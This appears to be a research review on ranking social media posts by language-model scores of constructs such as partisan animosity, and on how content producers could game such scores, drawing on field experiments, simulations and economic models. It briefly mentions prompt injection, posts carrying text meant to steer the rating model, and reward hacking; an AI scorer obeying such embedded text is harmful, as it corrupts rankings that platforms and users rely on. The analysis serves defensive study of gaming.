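# Many indicators, random audits and rotating scorers as defences against gaming of content ranking

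## What is construct-based ranking, and how could a producer game it?

Social media platforms such as Facebook, X and TikTok decide which posts each user sees first by scoring every candidate post and sorting by score. Construct-based ranking is a proposal to include in that score an estimate of a construct, which is a property that social scientists study but cannot observe directly, such as how much a post stirs up hostility between political parties. Researchers infer constructs from indicators, which are observable signs such as an answer to a survey question or a rating of a post's support for violence. The proposal has had modest success in field experiments, but it is an open question whether it would keep working once the people who write posts have learned what gets a post shown to more people.

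Most feeds start from engagement. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) explains that several models usually each predict one thing a user might do with a post. On Twitter, which has published its ranking code, these actions included replying, reposting, visiting the author's profile and clicking "not interested". A weighted sum or one further model then combines the predictions into a single score. Platforms have also long added terms that go beyond engagement. Facebook, for instance, surveyed users about particular posts and trained models to demote the ones that people click on but dislike. A construct score can therefore be added as one more weighted term, without new infrastructure.

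### From a codebook to a ranking

The recipe of Bernstein and colleagues has four steps:

1. Choose a construct that social scientists have already validated and that captures the value at stake.
2. Turn its survey or codebook (the written instructions that tell human coders how to rate text) into an automated model, typically a prompt for a large language model.
3. Check the model's ratings against those of human annotators.
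4. Put the score into the ranking algorithm.

The best-developed case is political. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) took eight variables from a large study of American partisans and wrote a prompt for each. The variables are collectively called antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity.

| Variable | Meaning | Signs listed in the prompt |
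|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | Name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Readiness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain | Support for such practices; name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Support for partisan violence | Readiness to use violent tactics against the other side | Support for such violence; name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
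| Support for undemocratic candidates | Readiness to overlook undemocratic conduct in one's own candidates | Support for such candidates; name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working with the other party | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
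| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other side | Terms that increase distrust, hate or prejudice; emotion or exaggeration; events that damage communities |
| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | Scepticism towards facts that favour the other side | Partial facts, or a political stance on a controversial issue; emotion or exaggeration |

The original scale measured people's attitudes. To rate posts instead, Jia and colleagues asked how far a post would promote each attitude in its audience. This adaptation is sensible, but evidence that the survey works on people does not automatically show that the ratings work on posts.

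Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts from January 2023 by hand, giving each post 1 (no sign), 2 (some) or 3 (strong) on eight variables. The eight ratings added up to a composite score between 8 and 24. The two coders agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .895 for the total, where 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's GPT-4 then replaced them as the scorer (the person or model that assigns the ratings), using the same coding scheme written as eight prompts. On 200 posts held back for testing, the model's totals correlated with the human totals at .75 (Spearman's rho, which compares rank orders).

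Agreement on individual variables was less consistent. Alpha was .32 on support for undemocratic candidates and slightly below zero, which is no better than chance, on support for undemocratic practices. The human coders had given 99% of the test posts a 1 on each of these variables, so there were very few posts expressing either kind of support for the model to detect.

GPT-4 is an old model by now, and a newer one might well agree better with the coders, but the test would still have the same limit. The people who wrote those posts in January 2023 had no reason to expect that anyone would score them for antidemocratic attitudes, so the correlation of .75 was measured on posts that nobody had written with the score in mind.

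*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method beyond politics to psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic human values, which include caring, tradition, achievement and humility. GPT-4o rates each post from 0 to 6 on every value, the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is the sum of weight times rating. On 4,562 posts with at least four human labels each, the model's ratings differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 for a single annotator. The researchers then showed 141 participants two unlabelled versions of their own X feed and asked which contained more content reflecting a value they held strongly. Participants picked the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Readers can evidently recognise the effect of ranking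 by one value, but recognition weakened when they combined several.

### What a post can lose without losing its hostility

The prompt for partisan violence shows how loosely a rating can fit its construct. It defines the construct as "willingness to use violent tactics against outpartisans" and tells the model to check for support for partisan violence, partisan name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration. A post with none of these gets a 1, a post with name-calling, emotion or exaggeration but no support for violence gets a 2, and a post with all three gets a 3.

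An angry post that insults the other party but never mentions violence therefore gets a 2 for supporting violence. A post that calmly argues for intimidating the other party's canvassers has A but neither of the B signs. The rule assigns it no rating, so the model has to choose one without guidance.

Name-calling and exaggeration are on the list because they tend to accompany hostility. Jia and colleagues added "emotion or exaggeration" later, while developing their coding scheme. It is a reasonable guide to ordinary posts, but it appears in all eight prompts, and name-calling appears in six, so an author who removes both from a post can change most of the ratings with one edit.

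Suppose a post tells one side of a political dispute, says that nobody can trust the other party, calls its supporters names and exaggerates freely, but endorses no violence and no undemocratic practice or candidate. Under the published rules, it scores 3 each for partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship, social distrust and biased evaluation of facts, and 2 each for undemocratic practices and partisan violence. That makes 16 out of a possible 18 on those six variables. (The rules for undemocratic candidates and social distance give it no clear rating.) If the author deletes the insults and tones down the language, but keeps the one-sided argument and the claim about trust, the total drops to 9, where the minimum is 6. A language model may not follow the rules so literally, but these edits would clearly still lower the score.

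### Gaming, improvement and the measurement model

A producer is anyone who makes content and benefits when it ranks higher. Producers game a score when they raise it without a matching change in the construct. If they raise the score by changing the construct itself, they have improved the post. "Raising" a score here means moving it in the direction that increases reach, which is down for a hostility score in a feed that demotes hostility.

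Psychometrics, the study of how to measure such properties, has a standard equation that makes the distinction exact:

indicator = intercept + loading × construct + error

In symbols, for indicator j of a given post:

xⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼη + εⱼ

Here η is the post's true level of the construct, which nobody observes. The intercept τⱼ is the average value of the indicator when the construct stands at zero. The loading λⱼ is the amount by which the indicator moves when η rises by one unit. The error εⱼ covers everything else that affects the rating, from an odd turn of phrase to a lapse by the scorer. Ratings with only three levels fit a straight line roughly at best, but the equation is good enough to think with. A composite score with weights wⱼ is then:

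S = Σwⱼxⱼ = Σwⱼτⱼ + (Σwⱼλⱼ)η + Σwⱼεⱼ

Jia and colleagues simply added up their eight ratings, which amounts to setting every weight to 1.

If an edit changes the construct by Δη, the score should change by (Σwⱼλⱼ)Δη, and that change is improvement. Any further change the edit causes in the rewarded direction is gaming, and it enters through the error terms. Analysts usually assume that the errors of different indicators are unrelated and so partly cancel when summed. But deleting the insults from a post shifts several of these errors in the same direction, so they do not cancel. If enough producers do this, the average rating at a given level of hostility also shifts, and analysts can look for that shift with tests of measurement over time.

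The toned-down post could be an improvement, gaming, or a mix of both. If its readers come away less hostile than readers of the abusive version, some of the drop from 16 to 9 is improvement that the platform should welcome. If they come away just as hostile, or more so because the argument now seems reasonable, the whole drop is gaming. The score is 9 in both cases, so telling them apart requires a separate measurement, such as a survey of readers.

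Goodhart's law says that a measure that tracks something well tends to stop doing so once people have a stake in the number. Bernstein and colleagues accept that any workable version of a value differs from the value itself, and that this gap allows reward hacking, which means doing well on the stated objective while missing its point. They also ask whether openness about the chosen values would help auditors or bad actors, but leave the question open. Jia and colleagues mention a cruder method, prompt injection, in which a post contains text written to steer the language model that rates it.

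### Evidence from the field

Jia and colleagues tested whether ranking by constructs affects readers, first with 1,380 American partisans and a mock feed of 60 political posts. Participants whose feed pushed antidemocratic posts to the bottom reported a quarter of a standard deviation less animosity than those whose feed was ranked by engagement. The researchers found the same effect in a second experiment with 558 people, in which GPT-4 rated the posts. However, a chronological feed reduced animosity just as much, and none of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices.

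Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran the first test on a live platform, X, in the summer of 2024. They reported it that year in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published the experiment in 2025 under a different title. The 1,256 participants who finished it had installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a server, where a language model counted how many of the eight factors each political post's text expressed. Posts with four or more counted as antidemocratic. For seven days after a three-day baseline, the extension moved these posts down in one treatment group's feeds and added more of them to another's, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

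On a thermometer from 0 to 100, feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.11 degrees with less exposure to the posts (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) and cooled by 2.48 degrees with more (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years' change in American polarization. The intervals only just exclude zero, but the two effects are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but no effect on emotions remained in the survey afterwards. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes.

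*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger and longer experiment. It randomly assigned 9,386 users to a control group or to one of five algorithms that altered their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. An index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations when results for the five algorithms were pooled (p < 0.05). The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the result on X, but the experiment on X measured only warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5 points came from people feeling less warmth towards their own.

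Time on the platform fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X. Users rated their experience a little worse. The study found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy between the parties, well-being or news knowledge. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, adds that none of the surveys placed inside the feed found a significant effect.

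The Challenge is also weaker evidence for construct-based ranking than its size suggests, because it tested a mix of algorithms. The two closest to construct-based ranking reordered posts by averaging classifier scores for attributes such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The version that only promoted these attributes had no statistically significant effect on polarization. The version that also demoted insults, identity attacks and moral outrage lowered it by 0.042 standard deviations. The largest estimate, 0.044, came from an algorithm that inserted news from 95 vetted outlets, but the algorithms' effects were not statistically distinguishable from one another. Together, the two field experiments suggest that ranking of this kind can shift feelings between parties by a point or two, with little loss of engagement.

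Neither experiment tests gaming. In both, the extension rearranged posts only on the participants' own screens, while everyone else saw the usual feed. A politician whose posts were demoted for a few hundred volunteers would hardly have noticed, and had no reason to write differently. In the experiment on X, a producer could have avoided demotion entirely for a post that showed four of the eight factors by removing one of them. Producers might also have avoided demotion by putting hostility in an image, since the model scored the text.

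Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture such second-order effects. They expect the effects to be helpful, reasoning that creators respond to ranking and would make more constructive content if it reached more people. But the same incentive also rewards gaming, and the experiments don't measure how much of the response would be real improvement and how much would be gaming. Producers may soon face this incentive in practice, because members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building a production system that would let Bluesky users choose feeds of this kind.

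A platform that adopted such a ranking could try four defences, alone or together:

- It can measure the construct through many indicators, so that a producer has more signs to fake.
- It can make the scoring unpredictable, for instance by drawing the weights by lot, so that a producer cannot know in advance which edits will pay.
- It can use several scorers, combined for every post or replaced from one period to the next, in the hope that an edit that fools one will not fool the others.
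- It can have people rate posts chosen at random, to catch gaming or to correct the automated score.

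## What happens when producers optimise against a score that stays fixed?

If a platform used none of these defences, producers would learn what its single, fixed score rewards and adapt to it. The resulting damage is the baseline for judging any defence. The field experiments on construct-based ranking don't measure this damage, because producers had no reason to adapt during them. The nearest evidence comes from two simulations in which language models play the producers, and from how publishers and political parties responded to ranking changes at Facebook.

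### Twenty rounds of rewriting

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated a population of documents whose authors keep editing them to raise their ranking by a language model. The setting is AI search rather than social media. When someone asks a chatbot for a product or an answer, the model draws on competing web pages, and site owners have begun to rewrite their pages to be chosen. The simulation covered six domains. In retail, video games and books, the model recommends products, and in web, news and debate, it answers questions. Each domain had 20 queries, with 5 to 10 documents competing for each.

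Every round went through the same loop:

1. **Rank.** Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query five times, in shuffled order, and the researchers averaged the ranks.
2. **Find the rewarded features.** A program measured 25 features of each document, such as word count, density of headings, number of named sources and similarity to the query. A logistic regression then identified the five features that most strongly separated the top 10% of documents from the rest.
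3. **Rewrite.** OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini edited a random 29% or so of the losing documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. Its instructions were to keep the facts and invent nothing.
4. **Evaluate.** At the start and after every fifth round, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the documents from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The average of the three ratings was the document's quality.

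Using models from three companies made it less likely that the judge shared the ranker's preferences. The researchers ran the loop for 20 rounds, with five random seeds.

The main measure was the correlation between a document's closeness to the winners' profile on the five features and its judged quality. A high correlation means that the features the ranker rewards are a good guide to quality. This correlation fell in every domain.

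| Domain | Correlation at start | After 20 rounds | Change | Average quality at start | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | .110 | .063 | −.047 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | .129 | .062 | −.067 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | .022 | .004 | −.018 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | .202 | .095 | −.107 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | .164 | .060 | −.104 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | .104 | .039 | −.065 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

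The correlations between the rewarded features and quality were weak to begin with, and on average they fell by more than half, from .122 to .054 (a mean change of −.068).

Quality barely changed in several domains and rose in retail, but the rewriting made resemblance to a winning document a weaker sign of quality. A platform that monitored only the average quality of its posts could easily miss this.

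Rewriting anything 20 times might weaken such a correlation, so Gao and colleagues ran a control in which the editor moved documents towards randomly chosen feature targets, with three seeds in each of three domains. The correlation changed by +.001 in retail, compared with −.047 in the main experiment, by +.014 in debate, compared with −.065, and by −.036 in news, compared with −.104. Optimising for the ranker therefore seems to weaken the correlation more than rewriting alone does.

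The individual numbers are noisy, though. In debate, the control started at a correlation of only .009, so there was little correlation to lose. Another version of the debate experiment, with a slightly different rule for which documents took part, started at .050 and ended at −.049. All three starting values were measured before any rewriting, yet they differ by more than the correlation fell in the main debate experiment. In news, the correlation climbed to .191 by round 15 before dropping to .060 at round 20. That the correlation fell in all six domains is better evidence than how far it fell in any one of them.

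The model's quality ratings are also only a moderately good stand-in for human judgement. They correlated at .58 with the ratings three annotators gave to 60 of the documents. Corrupted rewrites are a less likely explanation for the result, because an audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented content in 3.4%.

The simulated producers had a clearer view of what ranks well than real ones would, since they effectively saw every ranking, but they looked only one round ahead and ignored their competitors. The ranker scored relevance and helpfulness, not a construct such as partisan animosity, so the exact figure of −.068 doesn't carry over to a political feed. Gao and colleagues kept the ranker fixed and tested no defences. A platform could run the same loop on its own scorer with and without a defence, and compare the two declines.

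### Revising papers for a model reviewer

*CHASE* tracks a whole population of documents, while *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) examines how each item's score changes when its author optimises it. The study used 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main computational linguistics conferences. Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, reviewed each paper, gave it an overall score and then edited it in response to the review. This cycle ran ten times.

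The editor worked under one of three sets of instructions. The constrained version allowed only cosmetic changes, the default version neither forbade nor invited deeper ones, and the adversarial version let the model do whatever would get the paper accepted, including fabricating results. For comparison, the reviewer also scored the unedited papers ten times.

| Editing | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
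|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Constrained | 36% | 42% | 22% | 0.20 |
| Default | 31% | 44% | 25% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial | 36% | 36% | 28% | 0.10 |

Cosmetic edits raised the scores of 36% of papers. But 27% of scores rose without any edits, because the reviewer often gives the same paper a different score the second time. Cosmetic editing therefore added about 9 percentage points to the share of papers whose scores rose, and took about 6 points off the share whose scores fell. The effect size was 0.20, which is small by the usual convention. It was larger, at 0.32, among papers that the conferences had rejected, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell.

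Giving the editor more freedom did not help it. The default instructions had no statistically significant effect at the researchers' threshold of p < .001, and the adversarial ones had a significant effect only on rejected papers. Even with permission to invent results, the editor mostly added material about methods. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that safety training may have kept the model from outright fabrication, or that the reviewer marked down additions that contradicted the rest of the paper. A dishonest human author might be more willing to fabricate results and better at making them fit the paper.

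The set-up made gaming easier by giving the author the reviewer's exact model and prompt. The researchers did not test whether the edits would also raise the score a different model gave. The set-up also made gaming harder, because a separate check confirmed that each edit was of a permitted type but not that it raised the score, so the loop kept edits that lowered it. A producer who wrote several versions of a post, scored them all privately and published the best one would presumably gain more.

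No human reviewer read the edited papers either, and, as with the toned-down political post in the last section, the score alone doesn't show how much of the gain was gaming. The cosmetic editor mostly clarified and reorganised the text, which may have made some papers easier to follow.

### How publishers and parties responded to Facebook

Simulated producers adapt because a researcher designs them to. Testing whether real producers adapt requires separating two effects of a ranking change: the platform selects different posts from the existing supply, and producers may also start to write different posts. Counts of views and shares combine both effects.

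In January 2018, Facebook began to favour posts that prompt "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on company documents to describe the internal point system, in which a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30. Angry arguments produce a lot of comments. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that it had gone from half negative posts to 80%, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement.

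The Polish case counts as adaptation because the party says it changed what it posted. But the figure is the team's own estimate, and a party has an obvious motive to blame Facebook for its negative campaigning. A report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) adds that Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online, but it probably draws on the same internal document.

BuzzFeed's complaint to Facebook illustrates both effects. In autumn 2018 its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote that a divisive post about white people had gone viral while the company's videos and self-care articles struggled. This is selection, because BuzzFeed was already making all of these. He also wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", which is an incentive to adapt. Peretti was not a neutral source, because BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year.

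Much of what publishers noticed in 2018 was probably selection. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, had said in advance that users would see less content from publishers and that the effect would vary from page to page (Nieman Lab, 2018). Selection may also explain the results of a study of local American parties, described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. Shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones, even though the Democrats posted more often. The researchers could not establish the cause.

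Newspapers offer a cleaner comparison, because they often print an article under one headline and post it online under another. Facebook does not rank the print edition, so the print headline gives an idea of what the paper would have written without Facebook's influence. Shen's working paper *Platforms as Editors* (2025) uses this comparison to study Facebook's announcement on 19 July 2022 that it had changed its algorithm to reduce political content in feeds.

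Shen scored each headline's slant by whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or of Republicans in Congress. Each additional unit of slant in print was associated with a gap between the online and print headlines that was 0.71 units larger in the three weeks before the announcement, and 0.41 units larger in the three weeks after it. The gap also narrowed when the comparison covered two or four weeks on either side. The difference in emotional tone between the two headlines did not change.

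Selection had a separate visible effect. Average views per post dropped by about 27%, while the share of viewers who engaged with a post stayed about the same. The newspapers posted as often as before, but within weeks they began writing their headlines differently.

When a print headline was strongly slanted, the online version kept more of that slant after the announcement than before it, so this convergence was not a move towards moderation. Shen suggests that editors had less reason to rework a political headline for Facebook once Facebook was going to show it to fewer people.

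The slant score is also crude. A *New York Times* print headline, "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act", scored 0. The online version, which had "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" instead, scored −7.17, where negative numbers mean Democratic phrasing. If a platform ranked by this score, an editor could reword a headline to change its score substantially while keeping the same meaning.

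Producers can also adapt in the way the platform wants. Facebook changed its ranking in December 2013 and August 2014 to give quality news more exposure. Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, compared what German newspapers posted with what they printed. They estimate that the newspapers' output of substantive political news on Facebook rose by about 30%. That looks more like improvement than gaming, since the changes were meant to encourage substantive news. The newspapers were already writing such stories for print and only had to post more of them, which may have helped.

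### Why ordinary A/B tests miss adaptation

Platforms usually try out a ranking change with an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version and everyone else keeps the old one. This works well for measuring how users react. In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) argue that it works badly for producers, because a platform cannot easily assign them to separate groups and they often respond only after a delay.

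Their model, the exposure game, makes the first problem easy to see. Each of n producers chooses an item of content, which the model represents as a vector sᵢ of length 1. Each user is a vector c, and the inner product ⟨c, sᵢ⟩ is the algorithm's estimate of how much that user will like the item. The probability that the algorithm shows item i to the user is:

pᵢ(c) = exp(⟨c, sᵢ⟩/τ) / Σₖ exp(⟨c, sₖ⟩/τ)

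The temperature τ sets how random the recommendations are. When τ is near zero, each user sees only the item with the highest estimate, and when τ is very high, every item is about equally likely to be shown. A producer's payoff uᵢ is the average of pᵢ(c) over all users. In a Nash equilibrium, no producer can gain exposure by changing only their own content, so the equilibrium content is what the algorithm in effect rewards.

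Now suppose that a fraction q of users is in the test group. Because the payoff is an average over users, it splits into two parts:

uᵢ = (1 − q) × (average exposure under the old ranking) + q × (average exposure under the new ranking)

Suppose a post has the same reach per user under the old and new rankings, and an edit would reduce its reach by 1% under the old one but increase it by 20% under the new one. If a test gives 1% of users the new ranking, the edit changes the post's total reach by −0.99% + 0.20%, or −0.79%, so the producer has no reason to make it. The edit starts to increase total reach once about 5% of users have the new ranking, and after a full launch it increases reach by 20%. A small test can therefore show no gaming of a score that producers would game heavily after launch.

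A platform could remedy this by randomising producers instead of users, but it would have to hide each producer's posts from everyone outside the matching group of users, which would reduce the reach that producers are competing for.

Producers' delay in responding adds to the problem. The newspapers in Shen's study responded within weeks, but they were reacting to a public announcement of a change that affected their whole audience. Facebook's researchers wrote up the Polish party's shift 15 months after the 2018 change. In a quiet test, producers would have to work out the new rule from small changes in their own metrics. Running the test for longer doesn't solve this by itself, because the new ranking still applies to only a small part of each producer's audience.

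Adaptation by producers can even reverse the result of an A/B test. Hron and colleagues prove that when τ is high enough, it is close to an equilibrium for all producers to make the same item, aimed at the average user. When τ is low, producers tend to seek out and defend niches. Their simulations with 10 or 100 producers, using data on people's tastes in films and music, showed the same clustering at high τ. An engineer who adds randomness to widen the range of content users see might succeed in an A/B test, where the supply of content stays the same. After launch, niche producers would find it harder to reach their own audience and might switch to blander material, leaving users with less variety than before.

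Hron and colleagues therefore propose auditing an algorithm before launch by modelling how producers would respond, computing the content they would end up making, and checking whether it is what the platform wants. A loop like the one in *CHASE* could serve the same purpose, with language models instead of equations. The accuracy of either kind of audit depends on its assumptions about producers. Those in an exposure game know everything about the algorithm and their rivals, have full control over where their content lands, and can move it anywhere without effort or penalty. Rewriting takes no effort and carries no penalty for the producers in *CHASE* either. A real politician who drops the insults has to spend time on it and may lose supporters who enjoyed them, so an audit that leaves out these drawbacks will tend to predict more gaming than would occur.

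## How is the cost of gaming measured, and how much is enough?

Economists have a simple model of how much gaming to expect when gaming costs the producer something, such as staff time or lost followers. A field experiment in Kenya estimated such costs for people trying to change what their phones revealed about them. A platform could apply the same method to posts, but would first have to decide what it wants the cost to achieve.

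### A model with one indicator

Suppose that a score has a single indicator and that each extra point is worth b to the producer, whether in advertising income, donations or votes. Shifting the score by d points through gaming costs (c/2)d², where a larger c means that gaming is harder. Because of the square, each further point costs more than the one before. That seems right for a hostile post, where deleting an insult takes seconds but disguising the whole argument takes work. The producer's profit from gaming is:

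bd − (c/2)d²

The profit is highest when the next bit of score costs exactly as much as it brings in. The next bit costs cd, so the producer stops where cd = b, which gives:

d = b/c

Say a point is worth $10 and c is 5. The first point costs the producer $2.50 and the second $7.50, but a third would cost $12.50, more than it would bring in. The producer therefore games by two points, spending $10 to gain $20.

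Suppose a language model makes rewriting cheaper, halving c to 2.5. The producer then games by four points, spending $20 to gain $40. Both the shift and the spending have doubled, so a platform that sees producers spending more on gaming can't conclude that gaming has become harder.

How far automation lowers c depends on what c consists of. If 3 of the original 5 came from staff time and 2 from lost followers, a language model could cut only the first part. Reducing staff time to 0.5 would halve c to 2.5, but even eliminating it would leave c at 2 and the shift at five points. Automated rewriting may also gain few points. In the peer-review simulation by Hatzel and colleagues, ten rounds of automated editing raised scores only slightly.

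### What "enough" could mean

How large c has to be depends on the platform's aim. The platform might want to ensure that gaming brings no net gain, to make gaming more costly than improvement, or only to have a score that still puts posts in the right order.

In this model, some gaming is always profitable, because the first small shift costs almost nothing. Even with c at 100, the producer would game by a tenth of a point. Gaming stops only if there is also a fixed cost, such as the effort of learning what the scorer rewards or the risk of a penalty. A fixed cost of $15 per post would exceed the $10 profit at c = 5, so the producer would not game. At c = 2.5, the profit before the fixed cost is $20, so the producer would go from no gaming to a shift of four points. A gradual fall in the price of rewriting could therefore cause a sudden increase in gaming. The effort of learning the rule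 is a weak deterrent for a party that posts hundreds of times a month, since it has to learn the rule only once.

A more modest aim is to make gaming cost more than improvement. Suppose that improving the post by e points costs (k/2)e², so that the producer improves it by b/k. If k is 10, improvement adds one point. When c is 5, gaming adds two points, so a third of the total gain is real. When c is 2.5, gaming adds four points, and only a fifth of the gain is real. More than half of the gain is real only if c is larger than k, and even then some gaming remains. These figures assume that the two activities have separate costs. If they compete for the same staff time, cheaper gaming could also displace improvement.

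A feed that sorts posts mainly needs the right order, so it can tolerate a lot of gaming if everyone games equally. Suppose a feed demotes hostility, and post A scores 16 points while the milder post B scores 13. If both authors game by two points, the scores fall to 14 and 11 and the order stays the same. But if A's author has a c of 2 and B's author has a c of 10, they game by five points and one point respectively. The scores fall to 11 and 12, and the more hostile post now ranks higher.

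Equal gaming does matter if a platform uses a cut-off, as the experiment on X did, because every post just past the line can escape demotion. A scale with a minimum causes a similar problem, because posts already close to the minimum can't move much further, so heavy gaming pushes the scores closer together.

### Why unequal ability does more damage

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can push that action higher. An observer who sees only the final action can't tell how much of it comes from each. As the stakes rise or gaming gets easier, the observer learns more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

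A second paper, Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2021), contains an equation that fits the one-indicator model closely:

x = η + mβγ

Here x is the observed score, scaled so that a higher score means more reach, and η is what the score would be without gaming. The reward per point is β, which corresponds to b. The producer's own gaming ability is γ, and m measures how easy the score is for everyone to game. The product mγ corresponds to 1/c.

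If every producer has the same γ, all scores rise by the same amount, and a platform that knows this can subtract it without losing any information. If γ varies independently of η, the share of the variation in scores that reflects the construct is:

Var(η) / (Var(η) + m²β²Var(γ))

This formula depends on the spread of gaming ability, not its average. Suppose ungamed scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the shifts from gaming have a standard deviation of 1.5. The share is then 9/(9 + 2.25), or 80%. If automated rewriting halves every producer's c, the standard deviation of the shifts doubles to 3 points and the share drops to 50%.

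Halving everyone's costs therefore shifts some producers more than others. A producer with a c of 5 would go from gaming by two points to gaming by four, and one with a c of 10 would go from one point to two, so the gap between them would double. The outcome could be better if language models helped weak writers more than strong ones. If everyone ended up with the same c, gaming would increase but the order of the posts would recover.

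The effect of gaming also depends on who is good at it. If the most hostile posts come from professional campaigns that can test many wordings, those posts will move the most, which is worse than the formula suggests. If people who write mild posts were better at gaming, it would push hostile and mild posts further apart and might even help.

Frankel and Kartik propose giving the score less weight than the data seem to justify. In their model, a designer wants each person's allocation, such as a post's reach, to match η. Without gaming, the best weight on the score is 1. Once people respond to the rule, the designer re-estimates the weight, people respond again, and the process might settle at 0.7, where the re-estimated weight equals the one in use. Frankel and Kartik prove that a lower weight, perhaps 0.6, gives more accurate allocations. Because 0.7 is the best weight for the existing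 data, moving slightly below it loses almost no accuracy, while reduced gaming makes the data noticeably more informative.

The hard part is sticking to the lower weight. Refitting to the cleaner data collected at 0.6 might give a weight of 0.75, and a higher weight would probably do better in an A/B test because producers hardly adapt during one. Lowering the weight also works only if the score is one of several terms in the ranking. If a feed ranked posts by the construct score alone, multiplying every score by 0.6 would leave the order unchanged.

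### What it cost Kenyans to change how they used their phones

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) estimated c from people's behaviour. In Kenya, many lenders use phone data to decide who gets small loans, and some borrowers have learned to exploit this. The paper cites a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions and then took $30,000 in a day. Regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that paid people according to how they used their phones. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi.

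The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level, and set each participant a new challenge every week. The researchers then worked in four steps:

1. **Measure natural behaviour.** In control weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did with their phones.
2. **Pay for one behaviour at a time.** In other weeks, the app offered each participant a randomly chosen amount for a randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Some participants lost money for each action instead.
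3. **Estimate the costs.** Because the payments were random, the researchers could treat the extra calls or texts as a response to the money. The change per cent of payment gives 1/c.
4. **Build a rule that expects gaming.** Given these costs, they chose the weights that would predict best after people had responded to them, instead of the weights that fitted natural behaviour best.

People responded roughly in proportion to the payment, as the quadratic cost implies, although they reacted less to losing money than to earning it. The last column of this table applies d = b/c to the estimated costs.

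| Behaviour | Estimated c (cents per unit squared) | Predicted weekly increase at 1 cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in one's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Number of people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |
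| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | almost 0 |

Texts were easy to change, calls were harder, and patterns such as the day-to-day variation in texting hardly changed. In their August 2026 appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list costs for 64 behaviours, and the highest was for spending more time within half a kilometre of the Busara office. The very large costs show little more than that people barely responded, partly because the estimation method pushes costs upwards when the evidence for them is weak. The behaviours are also measured in different units, and a second of call time is not comparable with a text.

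Individual estimates are imprecise too. In the direct comparison, each extra cent paid per text led to roughly 25 more texts, with a standard error of 16. Tested together, though, the responses to payment clearly differed from zero (p < .001).

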